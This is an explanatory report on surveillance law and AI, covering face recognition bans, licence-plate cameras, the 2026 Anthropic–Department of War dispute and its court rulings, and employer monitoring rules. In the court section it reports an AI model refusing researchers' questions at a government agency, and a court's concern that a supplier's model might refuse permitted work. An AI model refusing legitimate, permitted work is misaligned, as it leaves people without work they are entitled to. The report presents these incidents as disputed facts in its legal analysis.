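In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing Total Information Awareness, a system meant to find terrorists by looking for patterns in records of travel, payments, medical treatment and much else. It was an early attempt at the kind of analysis that AI now makes easy. After a public outcry, Congress removed the programme's funding in September 2003 and closed the office that ran it, but parts of the programme continued elsewhere.

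In a classified annex, the same law preserved some of the tools for use abroad or against foreigners. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two central parts had moved to a research group at the NSA under the names Basketball and Topsail. Congress had allowed for this, so it was not necessarily a breach, but members of the public who thought the project had ended had no way to know that parts of it continued. Harris later wrote that research on protecting privacy, which the project's head had wanted built in, did not continue after the move.

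In 2003, Congress stopped DARPA from openly building a system to search Americans' everyday records. This achieved less than it seemed to, because the NSA had been secretly collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since 2001. Most of the legislators who voted to close the DARPA programme did not know about the NSA's, which Congress did not end until 2015.

### Face recognition bans in American cities

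Local bans are easier to study because journalists can request police records. By March 2023, Vermont and 21 local governments in other states had at some point banned police face recognition, according to a campaign group's count in Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?*.

*The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in two cities with bans had turned to other agencies for face searches. San Francisco's officers had asked for at least five since 2019, and the force said none had produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force since 2020. These are small numbers for large cities over four or five years, which suggests that the bans prevented most of the searches officers would otherwise have run. But they include only the requests reporters could document, and an officer who informally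 asks a colleague in the next town to run a search may leave no record in the city with the ban.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and let the ban expire in 2022, when violent crime was rising. Under the new rules, police could send a photograph to a state intelligence centre to investigate any of 47 "significant" crimes, from murder to purse snatching, which shows how much a conditional ban can permit. The city also considered requiring a judge's approval, but the judges declined the role because they didn't understand the technology well enough.

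By the time of Governing's article, police had received approval for ten searches, which had produced four possible matches. Officers made an arrest or obtained a warrant in two cases, and they caught one false match before acting on it. The system appears cautious, and its safeguards appear to work.

But from early 2023, officers had also been getting live phone alerts from Project NOLA, a private camera network that compared passing faces with its own watchlist. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that the alerts had played a part in at least 34 arrests, and that police had not told the city council about most of this use, although the rules required it. The police chief had paused the alerts a month earlier. The official log of ten searches was accurate but left out this more intrusive system. Officers in New Orleans had evaded safeguards in the same way that officers in San Francisco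 and Austin had evaded bans, by having somebody else run the software.

Virginia also moved from banning face recognition to regulating it. A 2021 law stopped local police from using the technology directly, although state police could still run searches for them. A year later the state allowed specified uses and required software that was at least 98% accurate across races and sexes in federal tests. Critics pointed out that those tests used clear photographs. In an article that Governing cites, lawyers reported a much higher rate of false matches when the same software compared images like those from surveillance cameras and cash machines.

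California's experience supports the worry that a moratorium may leave no safeguards when it expires. In 2019 the state barred police from using face recognition on body-camera footage for three years. Phil Ting, a state assembly member who co-sponsored the law, said three years was the most his colleagues would accept. An attempt to renew it failed by two votes. "We actually have no safeguards," Ting said in March 2023. He then proposed a bill to allow the technology with restrictions because he doubted the legislature would pass another ban.

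### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police expanded live face recognition under rules that courts have pushed them to improve. The leading case began in Cardiff, where South Wales Police scanned crowds from a van. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed they had scanned him twice, once while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and once at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018.

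In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its policies left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also prepared an inadequate data protection assessment and had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges agreed with a lower court that the scans had been a proportionate intrusion on Bridges's privacy. The force was therefore able to correct these failures and resume scanning, and it did so.

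Accuracy has improved a great deal. University of Essex researchers observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials and reported in 2019 that they could verify only 8 of 42 matches as correct. In the year to September 2025, the force deployed the cameras 203 times and recorded ten of its 2,077 alerts as false. It made 962 arrests, about one for every 3,300 faces scanned. Essex Police made one for every 19,000, though a force can raise its rate by choosing busy places and using a longer watchlist.

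Police use of facial recognition has spread at the same time. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) counts 13 British forces with facial recognition vans, and criticises the discretion officers still have in deciding what is proportionate. In early 2026 the Home Office announced plans for 50 vans across England and Wales.

In 2024, the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, near London Bridge after a false match. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a new challenge, arguing that the force's policy still left officers too much choice over where to put the cameras. The High Court rejected their claim in 2026, which means that a force can meet the standard in *Bridges* with a policy it writes itself, though Parliament could require more. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025,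 after forces had been using the cameras for more than eight years.

### Licence plates and symbolic safeguards

Some written safeguards do not restrain anyone. The American company Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles, read their plates and store the time and place. Its cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, according to Sania and colleagues. Police forces can share data, so an officer in one state may be able to follow a car across many others. Businesses and residents' associations also buy the cameras and own the data their cameras collect.

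An officer has to enter a reason before searching Flock, which in principle is the same safeguard as the FBI's written justification. But Flock's users often type something vague, and Sania and colleagues conclude that this makes audits ineffective. An auditor who reads "investigation" can't tell whether the officer was investigating a murder or looking for a former partner. The researchers also found that Flock can't detect when a user is abusing the system.

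A study that traced six AI systems in six countries from design to use calls such measures "symbolic safeguards", meaning accountability procedures that lack meaningful enforcement and so make a system look legitimate without constraining it. Another example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The military said that analysts checked each target against legal criteria, but investigative reporters found that the analysts spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male.

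The study can't show how common symbolic safeguards are. Sania and colleagues chose the six systems partly because enough public information about them was available, looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, and left features that prevent such practices for later research. One of their cases suggests that safeguards can work. Amsterdam officials dropped SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud, after bias audits.

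Flock's logs have also exposed abuses, mostly because officers were careless about what they wrote. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media found that a Texas officer had searched tens of thousands of cameras across the country for a woman. The officer's stated reason was that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later analysed more than 12 million searches and found that over 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. A Kansas police chief used the cameras 228 times to track his former girlfriend and her new partner. The log made it possible to count his searches afterwards but did not prevent them.

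Since 2024, the FBI has had approvals, outside audits and penalties to back up the written reason, while oversight of Flock searches depends largely on whether a local force or a journalist reads the log. Sania and colleagues recommend building safeguards into the software because users can ignore procedures. For example, a plate reader could block any search without a case number that matches an open investigation. This remedy also has risks, because the FBI's filters were part of the software and gave users a way around the controls.

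### Why the totals can't decide the question

Comparing Austin's 13 outside searches with the FBI's 278,000 improper ones is a poor way to judge whether bans work better, because the FBI serves the whole country and Austin has about a million people. More importantly, the court could count the FBI's violations because the FBI kept records of its searches, while reporters had to piece Austin's together from police correspondence. A higher count under safeguards may therefore reflect more abuse or better auditing.

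Governments did not choose between bans and safeguards at random. San Francisco banned face recognition in a city whose leaders already distrusted it, and New Orleans relaxed its ban when crime was rising. If crime later falls in one city, the technology may not be the reason. Britain could learn more from its new face recognition vans if the Home Office sent them to similar towns in random order, so that researchers could compare crime in towns that had received a van with crime in those still waiting. This would improve the evidence on benefits, but it would not reveal searches that officers had kept out of the log.

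## Can an AI supplier forbid surveillance that the law allows?

In *Chatrie*, Google's own policy limited how much location data the police received. A company that sells AI to the government can try to write a similar limit into the contract. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court after failing to agree on such a limit.

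### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a national security version. By January 2026 the usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

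That autumn the department asked for an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets a customer use an AI system for anything the law permits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put one in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

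Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

### The case for the supplier's limit

Anthropic told the department that AI had changed the surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In a public statement, Amodei gave the example of records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, which agencies can buy without a warrant. AI can combine thousands of these records, each of which may reveal little alone, into a detailed picture of a person's life, and can do this for a whole population.

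The company also doubted that Claude was ready for the work, because it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. That is a reason to wait for a better model, since the objection would disappear if later tests showed that Claude followed its instructions strictly. The objection about outdated law would then become more serious.

Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable.

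### The case for the department

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied on 26 February that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that the department had no interest in conducting any. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told CBS News that he had offered to acknowledge the relevant laws in writing, and that at some level people have to trust the military to do the right thing. On this view, a contractual ban adds nothing if it matches the law, and if it goes further, a company is making a rule that only Congress should make.

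Michael also objected to the practical effects. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer following an attacker might not have time for that. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

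The democratic part of this argument has some merit. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a company that forbids a kind of surveillance this year can permit it next year. But a seller who rejects a contract term doesn't control the buyer if the buyer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. The argument would be much stronger if only one company made a usable model.

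Anthropic had less power over the department's use of Claude than Hegseth suggested when he accused it of seeking "veto power". Once the department had installed Claude, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance therefore came with no way to detect a breach, a weakness it shared with most of the absolute bans that Schwab and colleagues studied.

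### What "lawful" allows

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether existing law was enough. Much of the answer depends on how the law treats data brokers, which collect personal information from phone apps, advertisers and public records and sell it. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the warrant rule in *Carpenter* also covers location records that an agency buys from a broker.

The department thinks it doesn't. Ronald Moultrie, then its senior intelligence official, wrote that he knew of no law or ruling, including *Carpenter*, that required a court order for data that companies and foreign adversaries could also buy. Senator Ron Wyden released that letter in January 2024, along with one in which the National Security Agency confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic. Those records show which computers connected to each other but not what anyone wrote. The Defense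 Intelligence Agency had told Wyden's office in 2021 that it bought phone location data in bulk. The department's manual on intelligence activities counts information as publicly available if the public can get it "by subscription or purchase".

Officials do face limits. Wiretapping people inside the United States without a court order is generally a crime. The manual requires an authorised intelligence purpose, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that agencies may keep about how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept American location data separate and required staff to get approval to search it, which it said it had granted only five times in two and a half years. But the agency set that rule itself and could relax it without a vote in Congress.

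In a hypothetical case, a military analyst has bought a year of phone location data for a city of a million people. She could follow a few phones by hand, but she could ask an AI agent to find every phone that had been near both a naval base and a certain mosque, work out where each one is at night, look up who lives there and write a page on each person. If each page cost the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid per forum user, pages on 10,000 people would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

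She would need an authorised purpose, and selecting people by their mosque could be unlawful discrimination. On the department's reading, though, she would not need a warrant, and no federal statute forbids the search simply because it covers everyone in the city. In a 2022 report, which the government released in 2023, a panel of advisers to the director of national intelligence found that commercial data covers nearly everyone and is of a kind that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting someone, if at all.

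American law has no accepted definition of "mass surveillance", so the phrase could not settle the matter. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines "electronic surveillance", but mostly as intercepting communications or installing devices to monitor people, so the definition generally excludes buying a database. A 2022 presidential order defines "bulk collection", but only for signals intelligence.

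Suppose the analyst searches her million phones for one suspected spy. The search would count as mass surveillance if the term means collecting data on everyone, but not if it means investigating people without suspicion, because she suspected the only person she was looking for. The department could therefore sincerely promise to avoid mass surveillance and still run the search.

Amodei wrote in an internal memo, which *The Information* published in March, that near the end of the negotiations the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. The memo gives only his side, and he later apologised for its tone. If it is accurate, the dispute was about almost exactly what the analyst does here.

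### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It published extracts from the contract on 28 February and, after criticism, added stronger language on 2 March.

| Subject | OpenAI's published terms | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | The department may use the system for all lawful purposes | Any lawful use except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
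| Private information | Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and department directives | Compliance is not enough, because those laws did not anticipate AI |
| Monitoring Americans, February text | No "unconstrained" monitoring of their private information, as consistent with the same laws | No mass surveillance, whether or not the law allows it |
| Monitoring Americans, March text | No intentional domestic surveillance, including deliberate tracking with bought personal data | The same concern about bought data, with no exception for lawful uses |
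| Intelligence agencies | Agencies such as the NSA may not use the service without a change to the contract | Foreign intelligence analysis is allowed |
| Detecting a breach | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters and cleared staff | Anthropic relies on the contract and cannot see how the department uses Claude |

The February text gave the department nearly everything Anthropic had refused. It forbade only unconstrained monitoring and tied even that limit to existing law, so it is hard to think of a lawful search it would have stopped.

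The March text is much closer to what Anthropic wanted, because it mentions personal data that the department has bought. It begins "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. But courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect, and that reading would give the sentence about bought data almost no effect, since the department regards such purchases as lawful.

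The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may be a bigger weakness. If the analyst told the software to look for foreign agents, and it profiled thousands of Americans in the process, she could say she never intended to track them. Surveillance under Section 702 picks up Americans' messages in a similar way.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws as they stood when it was signed, so a later change in the law would not give the department more freedom. OpenAI may also be better able than Anthropic to notice a breach, because it runs the model itself. In his memo, Amodei dismissed these technical protections as "safety theater". Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because they can't see the whole contract or how the department uses the system.

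### Two courts and two statutes

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and on 9 March the company challenged them in separate courts.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
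| Freedom of speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public statements | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended the government's measures in March. In August she held that the law on military procurement covers the risk that an adversary might secretly sabotage or subvert a system, not an open dispute over contract terms.

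She found strong evidence that the department's stated fear was a pretext. In the four-page memo the department used to justify the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet the day after Hegseth finalised the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The department also broke its own rules, because Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, supplied the risk assessment instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

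The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the department remained free to choose another AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic in her court could not make the department accept a ban on mass surveillance.

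The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, read the 2018 law differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions on privacy. But the company builds restrictions into Claude, and they thought the department could reasonably fear that it would design the model to refuse work that officials considered necessary and permitted by the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought this law, too, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

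The majority did not say that Lin had misread the statute she applied, but it and Lin gave very different weight to what appear to be the same two incidents. The majority noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that, according to the department, Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had quickly helped to fix the problem. She also found that an Anthropic executive had asked about the operation but done nothing to stop it, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

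The majority and Lin also differed on how much control a supplier keeps. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Lin had pointed out that the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. Her account of the technology is more detailed, but courts usually defer to the government's predictions about national security, and the majority read the 2018 law as requiring only that the fear be reasonable.

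The majority's reasoning could affect suppliers who build limits on surveillance into their software. A model that refused to profile Americans from bought data would be far harder to get around than a sentence in a usage policy. It would also be a clearer example of the control the majority treated as a risk.

### After the September ruling

The department may keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the military. Other federal agencies may still use it. Steptoe noted that, by 19 October, the department had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

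Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argues that the department bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a response, that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that the company warned American firms could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

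On 18 November, the government opposed the rehearing request, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). An earlier government appeal in the California case had been on hold while the judges in Washington decided.

### What the courts left open about surveillance

Neither court decided whether the department may use AI to analyse bought data about Americans, whether it needs a warrant, or what counts as mass surveillance. They didn't have to, because both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses.

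Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, points out that Lin also left open whether a limit on how customers may use a product is itself protected speech. She protected what Amodei said about the limit. If another court protected the limit too, the government would find it harder to penalise a company that refused to allow surveillance but never criticised anyone in public, though it could probably still buy from a competitor.

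A supplier can refuse to sell its AI for mass surveillance, but it can't prevent the surveillance if a competitor will sell without that restriction. While the September ruling stands, a supplier that refuses also risks losing other military work, including work as a subcontractor. That gives companies a strong reason to accept all lawful uses, and leaves Congress to decide what is lawful.

### Writing the limit into law

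In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban the Department of Defense from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the ban would apply no matter which company built the model. But it would cover only that department, so an immigration agency could still buy the same data and analyse it with the same software.

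The Surveillance Accountability Act, another 2026 bill, would require warrants. An older proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying many records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but it never became law.

These approaches would stop the analyst with a million phone records at different points. A ban on buying data would keep her from getting the records, whether she planned to search them with AI or a spreadsheet. A ban on AI surveillance would let her keep the records but not run the model on everyone in them, and lawyers would then argue about whether a search for one spy counted as mass surveillance. Under a warrant rule, she could look for the spy if she convinced a judge she had good grounds. The judge should refuse a request to search for everyone who had been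 near the mosque, but the department would still hold the records and could ask again.

Any of these laws would also need someone to detect violations. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Such reports could help if they covered the customer's misuse as well as the model's failures, but a supplier would have little to report unless it could see how the department uses its system. OpenAI says it has some access of this kind, while Anthropic had none. A law that relied on suppliers to report misuse would have to require the department to give them that access.

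## What limits apply when employers use AI to watch staff?

An employee whose company wants to record her keystrokes usually has to accept it or find another job. Her employer rarely needs a statute to authorize monitoring, because it owns the laptop, runs the network and writes the contract. In an OECD survey, 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool that automates part of management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

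### Why consent is weak at work

Under EU data protection law, consent is valid only if people give it freely and can withdraw it without negative consequences. European regulators doubt that employees can usually do either. British law has the same test. In February 2024, the UK's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The company had not offered staff a clear alternative, and the regulator thought they were unlikely to feel able to say no.

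A law that allows monitoring with consent allows nearly all monitoring, because employers can include a consent form in the paperwork new staff sign on their first day. Legislators who object to a practice therefore have a reason to ban it outright.

Consent could also come from a group with more bargaining power than an individual worker. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the staff's elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. This would do less for workers in the United States, where more than nine in ten in the private sector have no union.

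### The EU's ban on reading emotions

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of someone's body or behaviour. These include facial expressions, posture and typing style, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission's guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text. An employer may not use the rhythm of a woman's typing to work out whether she is angry, but the Act lets it analyse the words she typed, although data protection law still applies to them. This distinction is odd, because an angry message probably reveals more about her mood than her typing speed does.

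The guidelines read "workplace" broadly, so the ban also protects job applicants, and the Dutch regulator applies it to people working from home. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes two exceptions, for medical and safety reasons, which the guidelines interpret narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use fraud prevention to justify reading emotions. General monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't count as medical. Tiredness and pain are physical states rather than emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a camera that warns a lorry driver he is falling asleep.

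The ban doesn't cover customers either. A call centre may use software to detect angry callers as long as it doesn't also track employees, which takes some care when both voices are on the same recording. In 2022, before the Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank over such a system and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in calls. The authority also wanted a separate balancing of interests for employees, because they were in a subordinate position.

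Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, and a court will have to decide. The ban mentions only emotions, so the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it may not cover software that predicts from an employee's face on video calls that she is about to resign. Freshfields says the guidelines do cover intentions.

### Data that platforms may not use

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The directive, adopted in 2024, forbids a platform's automated systems to:

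- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, for example by joining a union
- infer sensitive facts such as ethnicity, migration status, health, religion or sexual orientation
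- identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database

These bans apply even if the worker agrees. The first covers any personal data, so a platform can't avoid it by analysing text. Other companies may also be covered. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* says the definition includes any business that uses automated monitoring or decision-making to organise paid work at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app.

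Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian report citing EUobserver. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

The delay matters because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. A courier in Berlin can't yet rely on the list against the app he works for, whereas the AI Act's ban needed no national law. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays over a directive on whistleblowers.

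### What employers in Europe may still do

Most monitoring falls outside these bans. Data protection law lets an employer process staff data for a legitimate interest, such as security, if the processing is necessary for that interest and the employees' own interests don't outweigh it. The employer must tell staff what data it collects and must assess the risks of intrusive systems before using them.

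The European Court of Human Rights set out a fuller test in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. It recorded his messages for just over a week in 2007 and accused him of breaking the rule. When he denied it, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée and brother. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

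By 11 votes to 6, the judges found that those courts had failed to protect his private life. They held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero." National courts must now ask:

- Did the employer tell staff in advance that it might monitor them, and how?
- How much did it collect, for how long, and did it read messages or only record that someone had sent them?
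- Did it have a good enough reason? Reading messages needs a better one.
- Could it have used a less intrusive method?
- What happened to the employee as a result?
- Did the employee have adequate safeguards, especially against the employer reading messages without warning?

This is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so much depends on the facts. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras that a supermarket pointed at its checkouts for ten days without telling the cashiers, because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft.

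A French case from December 2024 involved a much less specific suspicion. The data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined an unnamed property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company's software took regular screenshots and recorded an employee as inactive if she didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company could dock her pay for time she didn't justify or make up. It also filmed staff continuously, with sound. The CNIL said the software didn't measure working time reliably, because someone away from the keyboard may be in a meeting or on the phone. The regulator was able to act without an outright ban, but it did so only after the company had used the system on its staff.

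### American state laws

American employers have much more freedom. In New York, they must tell new staff in writing that their emails, calls and internet use may be monitored, and get a signed or electronic acknowledgement. After that, the notice law doesn't limit what employers collect.

California went further on 30 September 2026, when its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on AI at work. One forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called these practices "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), isn't limited to biometric data, so it probably covers software that looks for anger in emails.

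| | AI Act | Platform Work Directive | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Staff, job applicants and students | People working through platforms | Employees, public and private |
| Source of the inference | Biometric data only | Any personal data | Anything an AI surveillance tool collects |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | None | Safety, and some aviation and defence work |
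| When it applies | Since February 2025 | Once each country passes a law | From January 2027 |

California's safety exception may be broad. An earlier version allowed safety tools only if they didn't use AI to infer emotions. The final text drops that condition, and National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* says the exception's scope remains an important question. An employer might argue that it scans staff for anger to prevent violence. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, so scanning 10,000 employees could cost up to $5 million if courts count each employee as a separate violation.

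From July 2027, a second law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the employee in writing that it used the system and that a person checked. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about her. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. In a letter quoted in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025), he objected that it placed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools.

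This law works mostly as a human review requirement, though supporters call it a ban on robot bosses. One weakness is that, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer may corroborate the result using the same data that produced it. If the software recorded a sales assistant as absent because her badge didn't scan, a manager could confirm the absence by checking the same badge records. The law rightly puts the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that it used such a system. The employer must then prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

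### Does monitoring make people work better?

The best reviews don't support employers' usual justification for monitoring, which is that it improves performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Daniel Ravid and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring increased stress however the employer did it, though workers had better attitudes when it was open and less invasive.

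A separate review of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, and 0.11 between monitoring and stress. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Squaring 0.11 shows that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. So the average harm is small, but the average benefit to performance is about zero.

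Average results can hide uses of monitoring that work. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied software that alerted managers to likely theft by staff at 392 American restaurants and found that revenue rose by about 7%. That software looked for particular kinds of misconduct, while much office software measures activity in general. The reviews also include many laboratory tasks and older tools, so these studies can't show whether an AI system that reads every message would affect people differently.

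### Keystrokes as training data

Some employers record staff for reasons other than judging their work. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to record keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, with occasional screenshots, in a list of work apps and websites. Meta wanted the recordings to train AI agents that can use a computer. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. The company said it would use the data only for training, not for performance assessments, and that it had safeguards for sensitive material.

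Meta employees worried about privacy, and some feared they were training their own replacements. More than 1,500 signed a petition. In May, Meta cut 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. It later let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. One employee had used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the programme's log files and concluded that it also recorded websites visited, code changes and copied text. Meta's managers disputed this but gave no detailed technical explanation, IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* reports.

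In June, Meta paused its employee tracking programme after sensitive data about staff became visible across the company, according to Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Meta had mostly made promises about how it would use the data. Even if those promises were sincere, they would not have prevented the exposure, because limiting what data is used for doesn't control who can open a file.

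California's new laws would not have stopped the programme, because it did not infer emotions or fire anyone. In the EU, Meta would have had to show that recording its staff was necessary and that their interests didn't outweigh its own. Staff who worried about losing their jobs to the resulting AI agents would have had a strong interest to weigh against Meta's.

### Tracing leaks with ChatGPT

OpenAI reportedly uses AI to look for leakers. When an article about its internal affairs appears, security staff give the text to a "special version" of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool suggests files or channels that contained the information and shows who had access to them. The account comes from one unnamed source who spoke to *The Information*, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI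 reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

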